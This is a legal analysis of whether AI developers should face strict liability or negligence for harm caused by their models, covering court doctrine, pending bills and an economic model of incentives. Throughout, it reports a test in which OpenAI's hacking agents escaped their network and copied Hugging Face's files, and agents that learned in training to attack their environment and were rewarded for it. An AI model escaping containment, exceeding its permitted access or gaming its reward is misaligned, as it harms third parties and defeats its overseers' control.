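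### The factors applied to training, testing, release and use

The table applies the second Restatement's six factors to each activity. The entries are predictions, and a judge would weigh them together.

| Factor | Training | Internal testing | Release | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm? | Low for text prediction, higher once agents practise with tools | High for hacking tests without safeguards | Depends on the model and its users | Low for most tasks |
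| Is the harm likely to be great? | Only if the model escapes or someone steals it | Could be, if agents reach a hospital or a power grid | Could be, and the developer can't recall open weights | Rarely, outside deliberate attacks |
| Does risk remain after reasonable care? | Disputed | Disputed | Probably, with open weights | Usually little |
| Is it uncommon? | Yes, at the frontier | Yes, for now | Less so each year | No |
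| Is the place unsuitable? | Hardly applies | Arguably, if the network has a route to the internet | Hardly applies | Depends on the system the agent can reach |
| Do its dangers outweigh its value? | Disputed | Unlikely, since tests reveal dangers before release | Disputed | Usually not |

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due out in 2027, law professor Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability on the grounds that training a frontier model is not in common usage and that serious risk remains after reasonable care. The first point is hard to dispute, since a handful of companies dominate frontier development. An objection to the second is that training by itself hurts nobody, because a model is only a file of numbers until someone runs it.

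That objection was stronger when training consisted mainly of predicting text. Developers now also let agents attempt tasks with real tools and reward them for success. Sabin reports that during one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly learned to attack parts of their environment when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken, and some were rewarded for it. An agent that can attack its environment during training can also escape during training, so a court might see little difference between training and testing such a model.

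Henson relies on developers' admission that they don't know everything their systems can do, and compares them to the founders of the nuclear power industry, who knew that it could do enormous harm but not how much. Henson applies the six factors to a tool that hospitals use to pick patients for extra care, which favoured White patients over Black ones, and concludes that a court could find the tool abnormally dangerous. The tool is a weak test case for general-purpose models because it does only one job. Its wide use also counts against strict liability, though Henson would drop the common-usage factor, along with the one about place.

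The place factor may be worth keeping for software, because the relevant place can be a network as well as a physical location. OpenAI ran its hacking test on a network that had one route to the outside world, and its agents found that route. A judge could reasonably call that network an unsuitable place for the test, much as the trial judge in the acrylonitrile case objected to a switching yard beside homes.

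Developers' admissions support the view that care cannot remove the risk, but they can also hurt a claimant. The third Restatement requires the risk to be foreseeable, and a developer could argue that nobody can foresee what an unpredictable model will do. This defence would be weak in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had set out to measure how well its models could break into computers. A break-in was the kind of harm to expect, even if nobody could have predicted the route or the target.

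The size of the possible harm is easier to prove from the industry's own words. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed in November against five developers, collects such statements. In one, from the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry might be able to cover.

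### Could more care have prevented the breach?

This factor decided many of the cases Boston reviewed, and the Hugging Face incident helps a claimant least here. Each warning that OpenAI missed suggests that a more careful company would have stopped the test in June. The Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames models that OpenAI knew to be dangerous, a flawed testing environment and poor oversight, which are allegations of negligence. Posner refused strict liability for the acrylonitrile leak partly because carelessness had caused it, and OpenAI could quote that opinion against anyone who sued it in strict liability.

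A claimant can use the evidence against OpenAI to show that the company ignored its alarms, and probably win in negligence. She can instead argue that even the best-run laboratory would sometimes lose control of such a model, but the missed alarms are irrelevant to that argument. American procedure generally lets her plead both claims, but the jury will hear the same facts for each.

The second argument has some support. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the company ran, and the company may simply have been careless each time. The accidents at Anthropic and Meta are harder to explain by one company's carelessness. If several of the richest and most skilled developers all lost control of models within a few months, either the whole industry was careless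 or ordinary care was not enough. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, written for practising lawyers, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

A court would need to hear from engineers about what a safe test looks like. Perhaps OpenAI could have copied every software package the models needed onto the test machines in advance, then disconnected those machines from all other systems. If the test would have worked equally well in isolation, care could have removed nearly all of this risk. But if models that people will use online have to be tested on something like the real internet, some danger remains even with care.

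How a judge describes the activity matters here too, as it did for underground petrol tanks. Care usually seems to be enough if the activity is "testing AI models", but no inspection would have helped if it is "running hacking agents behind software with an undiscovered flaw". The flaw in Artifactory was unknown, like the crack in the chlorine valve that was too fine to find. Still, a company that tests whether agents can find unknown flaws should expect them to find one, and could plan for that.

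### Sellers and users

Ramakrishnan raises a doctrinal objection that applies however careful the developer was. Courts have applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things but have generally refused to apply it to those who sell or distribute them. In a 1985 case against the gun maker Freedom Arms, an Oregon court emphasised that the danger must be inherent in the activity itself. A comment in the third Restatement applies the same reasoning to gun sales, which become dangerous only through "improper use". In 2013 a North Carolina court added that possessing a legal but dangerous object does not make its owner automatically liable when someone else takes it and commits a crime.

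These cases fit most releases of general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet, and another that sends email so efficiently that a criminal can spread far more malware. Both models contribute to a crime, but through ordinary skills that most people use honestly. A rule that made developers pay in every such case would make them insurers of their customers' crimes, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept that.

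Someone who modifies a model can also make the mistake. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. The university may well have to pay, but it is hard to see why the original developer should, unless it had reason to distrust the university.

None of this would have helped OpenAI in July. It had not sold or released the prototype, no customer had misused it and no other company had altered it. OpenAI held the weights, switched off the filters, set the task and supplied the computers. It was closer to a blaster than to a gun shop. Ramakrishnan accepts that risks also arise during development and internal deployment, and that liability rules need to deal with them. One difference is that a blaster means to set off the explosion, while OpenAI did not mean its models to attack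 Hugging Face. But strict liability does not require intent to harm, and the owner of the reservoir in *Rylands* had not meant to flood the mine.

A California law in force since January 2026 largely prevents OpenAI from arguing that the models acted on their own. The provision, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, including that testing was abnormally dangerous.

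A developer that offers a model through an API has more control over its use than a gun shop has over a gun, but less than a blaster has over explosives. The customer chooses the task, but the developer runs the model on machines it controls and can cut the customer off. Porcaro would make the company hosting the model and the person using it jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the full sum from either. Under existing law, a claimant could compare the host to a company storing chemicals for a customer, since Posner thought that storers had more control than shippers. The host would reply that its customers mostly ask for help with letters and spreadsheets, and that chlorine has no use as harmless as these.

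Developer A, which released its model's weights, has the best defence under these cases because it did not run the agent that damaged the hospital network and had no power to stop it. The attacker carried out the dangerous activity, and the hospital can sue the attacker without any special rule, if it can find the attacker and the attacker can pay. Company C is more exposed than A if it hosted the agent on its own machines. A court that accepted Porcaro's argument could hold C liable as the host, but it would have to extend the doctrine.

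A claimant could try a narrower theory, under which releasing a model is abnormally dangerous only if the model has an exceptionally dangerous capability, such as designing a new pathogen, rather than an ordinary one, such as sending email. Ramakrishnan thinks the cases in between are the difficult ones. Even if a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself counts, it is unclear whether a model that only finds weaknesses in sophisticated code should count too, or one that finds them only in simple code. Each ability creates a different amount of risk, and the developer needs a stronger reason to release a model that has it in some cases than in others. A judge who weighed these differences would be doing what judges already do in negligence cases.

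That criticism is less damaging in a case about internal testing. OpenAI had chosen a benchmark that measures how well models break into computers, removed the usual safeguards and picked its most capable models. A judge could find that this test involved dangerous skill without deciding exactly where dangerous skill begins.

### Will dangerous models become common?

Ramakrishnan expects the third Restatement's exemption for activities in common usage to defeat more claims as other developers catch up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in April 2026 that open-weight models from China would have the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. Once many companies offer such models, a court will find it harder to say that developing one is uncommon.

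The prediction about models is plausible but does not settle the legal question. Blasting is still the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity, even though firms all over the United States do it, because few people blast rock compared with the number who drive. Fifty companies training frontier models would still be a small group. Many people use chatbots, but a court need not treat using a technology and building it as the same activity.

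The argument that drivers endanger one another equally also fits developers poorly, since Hugging Face does not run hacking agents against OpenAI. Because Hugging Face is in the AI business, OpenAI could argue, as Cyanamid did about the railroad, that the victim had accepted the risks of its trade. But a company that hosts other people's models and datasets has not obviously agreed to let an agent steal test answers from its servers. A hospital or a government department has accepted even less of that risk, since it is not in the AI business.

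Tests like OpenAI's were still unusual in July 2026. If they become routine at dozens of companies, the claim will weaken even if the tests are no safer, which is the result Shavell objects to. The second Restatement is more favorable to claimants because how common an activity is counts as only one of six factors. A claimant's chances may depend on which Restatement the state's courts follow.

### What Hugging Face lost

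Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has centred on physical harm to people and property, not on financial loss or stolen data. Hugging Face's servers are movable property, which the doctrine covers, but the agents mainly copied files, leaving the originals in place. Hugging Face also had to investigate, repair its systems and replace exposed passwords. A judge might treat some of that expense as the cost of repairing damaged machines, or might call all of it purely economic loss.

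The same problem would affect part of the hospital's $40 million in losses. The ruined equipment would count as damaged property, but the hospital's own losses from the lost data and cancelled operations are much more doubtful. A patient injured because a monitor failed would have a claim for physical harm, the kind of case to which Porcaro thinks courts could most easily extend the doctrine. Courts would still have to accept that the defendant's activity was abnormally dangerous.

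Ramakrishnan's preferred version of negligence might serve Hugging Face better than strict liability as it stands. Ramakrishnan would widen the duty of care so that victims could recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, as breaking into a company's servers and taking its files plainly does. Ramakrishnan would also let victims take such a case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Hugging Face would then have to prove that OpenAI's models broke in and took the files, which OpenAI admits, and OpenAI would have good reason to produce evidence of its precautions. Courts have yet to adopt either proposal for AI models.

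Hugging Face is the best-placed claimant to seek a first ruling on abnormal danger, but it has not gone to court, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he had no plans to sue. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that he wanted a complete record of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither.

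Other plaintiffs have sued, but on different grounds. In September a legal nonprofit accused OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law, and OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". California's Attorney General brought claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and the four nonprofits also relied on unfair-competition law. These laws are useful to claimants who want a court to change a company's behavior, whereas strict liability compensates people who have been harmed. Neither the Attorney General nor the nonprofits are suing over damage to their own computers.

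### England and India

An English court would very probably refuse to apply *Rylands* to a model. Since *Transco*, the rule has protected only interests in land, so neither an injured hospital patient nor a company whose data an agent copied would have a claim under it. A claimant would also have to persuade the judge that a program sending commands over the internet is a dangerous thing escaping from the defendant's premises.

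Victims in England would therefore rely mainly on negligence, and the Hugging Face breach may help them. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* that, because the breach attracted so much attention, the next organisation in OpenAI's position may find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the consequences.

Indian judges have more discretion, since *Mehta* covers any business that threatens the health of its workers or neighbours, not just chemical works. A developer whose agents shut down a hospital would threaten people's health, though the patients might live far from its offices. A stranger's act is no defence, so the hospital's lawyers could compare the user of Developer C's agent to the man who tapped the electricity board's line in the cyclist case. Developer A would answer that the board was still running the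 line when the cyclist died, whereas A did not control the copy of its model that did the damage.

Kachwaha & Partners thinks Indian judges may not do this without a statute, but the 1996 ruling against the Rajasthan chemical companies is strong evidence that they may. Nobody doubted, however, that those companies' business was hazardous. A judge asked to call a software company's business hazardous would have no comparable precedent and might prefer to leave the decision to Parliament. The judge could also avoid the question in a case like Hugging Face's, because copying files from a server does not threaten anyone's health.

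## What have legislatures proposed or adopted?

A legislature can impose liability without fault by declaring an activity abnormally dangerous, without having to weigh the six factors. The courts then decide only who caused the harm and how much they owe. A legislature can also protect developers from claims that victims could otherwise bring. Since 2020, politicians and campaigners have drafted AI measures of both kinds, along with several that require the victim to prove carelessness or a defect.

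| Measure | What must a victim prove about the defendant's conduct or product? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (model bill for US states) | Nothing | No state appears to have introduced it |
| CLAIM Act (US House) | No carelessness | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| European Parliament's 2020 text | Nothing, if the system is on a high-risk list | The Commission never proposed it |
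| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Carelessness, a defect or a broken warranty | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| Blackburn draft (US Senate) | Breach of a duty of care, or a defect | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Lack of reasonable safeguards against hacking | Announced in autumn 2026, not passed |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Fault, with help in proving causation | Withdrawn in 2025 |
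| RISE Act (US Senate) | An exception to the developer's immunity | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Intent or recklessness, if the developer has published its safety reports | Does not appear to have passed |

### Three proposals without fault

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published the most direct proposal in July 2026. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, argues that companies releasing the most powerful models should face the same rule as everyone else who carries on an ultrahazardous activity. The text of the bill, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. A claimant would have to prove three things:

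- the defendant is a frontier AI developer, as the bill defines one;
- its model caused the harm;
- the harm was catastrophic, for example because it killed 100 people or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

The bill's opening findings closely follow the Restatement. They describe a high risk of grave harm that reasonable care cannot eliminate, and a small number of companies that profit from the activity. A claimant would no longer have to persuade a judge of these points. Because the declaration covers release as well as training, it would also override the cases that protect people who merely sell guns and other dangerous things. A developer could not argue that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

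The bill is less clear about misuse by strangers. It makes a developer liable for "all catastrophic harm" that its model causes, which sounds like absolute liability. But it also calls the activity abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", so a developer could argue that the common law's defences apply. The bill also excludes anyone whose contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause of the harm. If a terrorist used a model to attack a power grid, the developer would argue that the crime broke the chain of causation. A legislature that wanted the Indian rule would need to state it expressly.

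The right to sue also needs redrafting. The bill gives it to "any person suffering catastrophic harm from a violation" of the strict liability section. That section prohibits nothing, so it is hard to say what would violate it, and one person cannot suffer a harm defined by 100 deaths. A judge would probably read the words to cover anyone injured in a catastrophe. Deaths from separate accidents over twelve months can also be counted together, so the first victim's family might not know whether the Act applied until many more people had died.

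The hospital might pass the harm test, since an attack on its network could count as disrupting critical infrastructure. It would still recover nothing from Developer A or B under this bill, because A's training run, and B's smaller one, fall below the compute threshold in the definition of a frontier developer. That threshold is in brackets, however, for each state to set. The bill exempts deployers such as C, but they can still face claims under other law. It also voids any contract that would make a customer cover a frontier developer's liability under the Act.

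On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a federal proposal that Targeted News Service identifies as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A victim would therefore have to link the injury to the developer's agent, but would not have to show that the developer made a mistake in building or testing it. If the draft covers agents still being tested as well as released ones, Hugging Face would not have to argue over whether the testing was abnormally dangerous.

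A week earlier, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm had suggested a narrower rule to a Senate subcommittee. He would make developers and deployers strictly liable for deaths and serious physical injuries connected to an AI-related cyber incident, LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The rule would cover a patient seriously injured when a monitor failed during the attack on the hospital, but not the hospital's losses in equipment, data and interrupted work. For those losses, Ohm would let victims of an agent's cyberattack sue for damages under the federal hacking law.

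The European Parliament supported liability without fault before any of these Americans did. In October 2020 it asked the European Commission to propose a regulation under which the operator of a high-risk AI system would pay for the harm it caused. The only defence would be *force majeure*, an extraordinary event beyond anyone's control. An annex would list the high-risk systems, much as the environmental directive lists industries. For all other systems, the operator could avoid liability by proving that it was not at fault. Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself, and the Commission chose a different approach.

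The 2020 text covered both the operator who controlled a system's use and benefited from it and the "backend" operator, who continuously defined the technology's features and supplied data and essential support. A company that runs a model behind an API seems to be a backend operator, but one that releases open weights and has no further involvement probably is not. The text was written before ChatGPT, for systems with a specific purpose, so the same model could be on the high-risk list when a hospital used it for triage but not when a novelist used it for dialogue. A 2025 study by the law professor Andrea Bertolini, commissioned by Parliament's legal affairs committee, also recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator for victims to sue.

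### Proposals that keep fault or defect

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* says that it would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. That would settle the doubt over whether software counts as a product. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's analysis, identifies four grounds on which a victim could sue a developer:

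- **Defective design.** The claimant must show that the developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system. She would usually point to a reasonable alternative design, but she could instead argue that the design was manifestly unreasonable.
- **Failure to warn.** She must show that the developer's warnings or instructions were inadequate.
- **Express warranty.** She must show that the system did not live up to a specific promise.
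- **Unreasonably dangerous defect.** She must show that the defect was there when the developer deployed the system.

The plaintiff must also prove that the failing caused her harm. The first ground is close to negligence, and the fourth is closer to an ordinary claim over a defective product, such as a flawed valve. Neither makes the developer liable for damage caused by a well-designed model.

The hospital would struggle to use the first ground against Developer A. The obvious alternative design is a model whose safeguards survive fine-tuning, but nobody yet knows how to build one. The hospital would therefore have to argue that A should have kept its weights private, which a judge might regard as a different way of doing business rather than an alternative design.

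The bill would make deployers liable in fewer situations than developers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* lists two: substantially modifying a system and intentionally misusing it contrary to its intended use. Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could bring claims. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* adds that the law would apply to any suit filed after enactment, whenever the harm occurred. Developers would therefore be open to claims over models they released before the law existed.

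Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, circulated a much broader draft in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. A claimant relying on that duty would have to show that the company did too little to prevent a foreseeable harm. PYMNTS reports that the draft also allows claims over defective designs and unreasonably dangerous products. Because the draft would also change copyright law and end Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for users' posts, it is hard to tell how much support its liability provisions would have on their own.

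Hawley's second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, came after the summer's hacking incidents. Hawley wrote it with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on proof of intent, which is difficult to establish when an agent broke in without instructions. The bill would amend that law, with civil and criminal penalties and different tests for the two kinds of defendant. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the fullest account of them, in Chinese. An operator is liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. Against a developer, the claimant or prosecutor must show two things:

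- the developer knew, or should have known, that the agent was able to hack;
- it did not put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent hacking.

This is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than Hawley's public description of the bill suggests. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes Hawley condemning products made in "a reckless kind of way", and recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk. The case against OpenAI over Hugging Face would be strong under either standard, since the company was testing its agents' ability to hack and let the test continue after the June warning. A developer that had isolated its test properly and still lost control would probably not be liable.

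Accounts differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reported on 1 October that they had. LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

Some state legislators also want to apply product liability to AI. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere that would treat an AI system as defective if it is unreasonably dangerous, has a design flaw or comes without adequate warnings. Other state bills would protect companies that follow a recognised risk management framework. Such protection makes sense only where liability depends on the company's conduct, as it does in negligence, so it would defeat the purpose of a strict rule.

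In Europe, the Commission answered Parliament's 2020 request with the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022. Victims would still have had to prove fault under national law, so the directive would not have created strict liability. It would have helped them prove negligence, because a person harmed by a model rarely has access to its logs. A court could have ordered the company behind a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and in some cases could have presumed that the company's fault had caused the system's behaviour unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so that October. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, but claimants must still prove a defect.

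### Shields for developers

Illinois also considered a bill, SB 3444, that would have made developers harder to sue, and OpenAI supported it. A frontier developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm", such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, if it had published its safety, security and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

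The ARCH Act and Illinois's SB 3444 both separate mass disasters from ordinary accidents at a similar point. For mass disasters, ARCH removes the need to prove carelessness, while SB 3444 would have made carelessness insufficient for liability. Oddly, a developer whose carelessness contributed to one death could have been sued in negligence under the Illinois bill, but might have owed nothing if the same carelessness had contributed to 100 deaths. Supporters of the bill could reply that only the largest claims threaten a developer's survival, and that a company should know in advance how to avoid them. But publishing a report is a weak condition for avoiding liability, because a company can accurately describe inadequate precautions.

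Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower immunity in 2025. Her RISE Act would protect a developer from liability when a doctor, lawyer, engineer or other "learned professional" makes an error while using its product at work. The developer would first have to publish the key design specifications and a model card, which describes the model and its limits, according to PYMNTS. If a doctor relied on a model's reading of a scan and missed a tumour, the patient could sue the doctor but generally not the developer. The bill would still allow state claims for fraud, knowing misrepresentation and conduct outside professional use, according to Congress.wiki's copy of the text. It would not change who is liable for the attack on the hospital network.

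The RISE Act is based on the theory that a professional who knows how a model works can check its answers. This is reasonable for an engineer who can test a calculation. It is weaker when the model is better than the professional at the task, because published specifications don't show a doctor what the model detected in a scan.

Congress could also protect developers by overriding state law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. A memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that the provision would block wrongful death and product liability suits as well as regulation, because the Supreme Court has treated such suits as a form of regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

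Newer federal drafts are more limited. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (2026). Developers that failed to comply would face civil penalties, but these would not compensate anyone who was hurt. The override would likely cover a state ARCH Act, which declares development itself abnormally dangerous. Trahan's later CLAIM Act could fill part of the resulting gap with a federal rule, but only if Congress passed both bills.

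DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers did not expect it to get out of committee.

Sen. Blackburn's draft would interfere less with the states. According to a summary from her office, the draft does not override laws of general application, so ordinary negligence claims would survive. That exemption would not cover the ARCH Act, which applies only to AI developers. But Barnes & Thornburg point out that the draft also lets states enact stronger protections than its own, and a state could use that provision to defend strict liability.

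### The White House prefers existing law

The Trump administration wants courts to hold developers accountable under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, agrees that existing liability law would work better than new rules. In October a White House task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences.

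Taken literally, Bessent's sentence describes liability without fault, but the existing law he wants to rely on mostly does not provide it. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Weil warned Bloomberg, in a remark Stanciuc quotes, that an agent might do what would land a person in court for a crime, "and yet no one could be liable".

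The administration's position has advantages because negligence law already applies to every developer, needs no definition of a frontier model and can adapt to incidents that no drafter imagined. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that consumer protection and product liability law can provide much of the needed regulation while Washington is deadlocked. Eastland's sources were less confident, because few precedents establish how careful a developer must be or how responsibility divides between the developer and the user. Courts can answer those questions over time, but only if victims sue and do not settle. Most of this law is state law, so anyone who wants to rely on it has a reason to oppose a broad federal override.

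### What has become law

No jurisdiction appears to have enacted liability without fault specifically for general-purpose models. The closest American statute is a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars defendants from blaming the AI itself. Jones Walker, a law firm, notes that the law does not create strict liability and that defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and the victim's share of the blame.

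The proposals that impose liability without fault are the furthest from enactment. The ARCH Act has no known sponsor in any state, the CLAIM Act is a discussion draft, and the European Commission rejected Parliament's text and proposed a fault-based directive, which it later dropped. The AI LEAD Act and Hawley and Murphy's bill have sponsors from both parties, and both base liability mainly on whether the developer behaved unreasonably or sold a defective product. Bills in Congress lapse when its two-year term ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

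## Would liability without fault lead to safer decisions than negligence?

The bills in Congress differ mainly on whether a careful developer should pay for the harm its models cause. Making it pay would compensate more victims, but it would make people safer only if it changed what developers do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, built the economic model behind most arguments on this question. The model separates the decision about how much care to take in an activity from the decision about how much of the activity to do, since both affect how many accidents happen.

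Negligence and strict liability both give drivers a reason to be careful, but only strict liability gives careful drivers a reason to drive less. A driver who keeps to the speed limit and watches the road may still hit a pedestrian, and the risk grows with every mile. Under negligence, that driver would not have to pay for the injury, and so may go for a drive on a whim. A strictly liable driver would pay for every injury, and so would make only the trips worth more than the harm they are likely to cause.

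### One release, three levels of care

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model and how much to spend on testing and safeguards. The figures are in millions of dollars. Expected harm is a harm's size times its probability, so an expected harm of 5 could be a one-in-eight chance of a $40 million attack like the one on the hospital.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
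|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Extra | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Moderate care is best for society because it costs 2 and prevents 5 in harm, while extra care costs another 4 and prevents only 1 more.

Under negligence, a well-informed court would treat moderate care as reasonable care. A developer that took moderate care would spend 2 and owe nothing for accidents, while one that took no care would expect to owe 10. Under strict liability, the developer pays for care and harm, so it faces the totals in the last column and again chooses moderate care, which means the two rules work equally well so far.

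The two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to release the model at all. A careful developer releases it if the private benefit, meaning revenue less other costs, is more than 2 under negligence or more than 7 under strict liability. If the private benefit is 4 and nobody else gains anything, releasing the model leaves society worse off by 3. The developer would still release it under negligence, because it would make 2, but not under strict liability, because it would lose 3.

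The same reasoning covers smaller choices, such as how many customers to accept or how many hacking tests to run. It also applies to prices. Under negligence, a careful taxi firm does not have to pay for injuries to pedestrians, so its fares can leave out that cost and people take too many taxis. A developer could likewise leave the cost of injuries to strangers out of the price of its API. If the victims are customers, they will allow for the remaining risk when they buy, but only if they know how large it is. Few chatbot users know how often a model gives dangerous medical advice, and this favours strict liability for their injuries too.

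The model assumes that courts cost nothing to run and that injurers can pay whatever they owe, but a developer might be unable to pay after a catastrophe. The example also leaves out precautions that victims can take. The hospital could keep offline backups and fix known flaws in its software. Under negligence, it would bear the losses that careful developers cause, so it would have a financial reason to take every worthwhile precaution. Under strict liability, it would recover those losses unless a court found the hospital itself careless, so it might skip precautions that a court was unlikely to ask about.

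Shavell proved that no rule based only on care and harm gives both injurers and victims fully correct incentives. A lawmaker therefore has to judge whose behaviour matters more. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues that the injurer's usually does, partly because people already have strong reasons to avoid being hurt. As Shavell accepts, that argument is weaker when only property is at risk, so it supports strict liability more strongly for a patient's injuries than for the hospital's ruined equipment.

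### Benefits that the developer does not capture

Now suppose the model helps people who pay the developer nothing, perhaps because researchers use it to find a cure that others then sell. The developer's private benefit is still 4, and the developer still takes moderate care.

| Outside benefit | Society's gain or loss from release | Under negligence | Under strict liability | Strict liability plus a subsidy equal to the outside benefit |
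|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 + 0 − 7 = −3 | Releases | Does not release | Does not release |
| 2 | 4 + 2 − 7 = −1 | Releases | Does not release | Does not release |
| 6 | 4 + 6 − 7 = +3 | Releases | Does not release | Releases |

Strict liability gives the wrong result when the outside benefit is 6. The developer pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit, so it withholds a model that would have left society better off. This is Ramakrishnan's main economic objection to strict liability, which draws on earlier work by the law professor Keith Hylton. A general-purpose technology, like the internet or the computer, is especially likely to benefit people who never pay its maker.

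Negligence gives the right result in the last row partly by luck. Under negligence, a careful developer ignores both the remaining harm of 5 and the outside benefit, and the two errors cancel exactly only if the outside benefit is also 5. If it is smaller, negligence allows some releases that do more harm than good. Strict liability sets the bar for release too high by the full outside benefit, so it prevents some releases that would do more good than harm. In this example, the bar is closer to the ideal under strict liability if the outside benefit is less than 2.5, and under negligence if it is more.

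Shavell makes the same point about a blasting firm that causes $5,000 of harm per job and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefit. Ideally the firm would pay the difference, $4,000. It pays $5,000 under strict liability, but nothing under negligence if it is careful. Shavell accepts that either rule alone may do better, depending on the figures, but would combine strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy so that the firm pays a net $4,000.

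Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, applies this argument to frontier models. Grants, tax credits and prizes, on which Congress already spends billions of dollars, can reward AI development that helps outsiders. Excusing developers from paying for harm would be a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy", because it would be worth most to the developers whose models did the most damage. Weil also doubts that strict liability would deprive society of many useful models. If a developer can make a model safer without making it much less useful, the threat of liability will mostly lead it to do so.

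Ramakrishnan replies that nobody could calculate the right subsidy for a technology with so many unpredictable uses. Even a generous subsidy for releasing a model could fail, because the developer also decides what the model will do. Suppose people ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine. Answering earns the developer 0.2, brings users and their families a further benefit of 3, and leads to expected harm of 1 because a few people misuse the information. Society gains 2.2 from the answers, but a strictly liable developer loses 0.8, so it trains the model to refuse. A subsidy of 6 doesn't change this, because the developer receives it whether or not the model answers.

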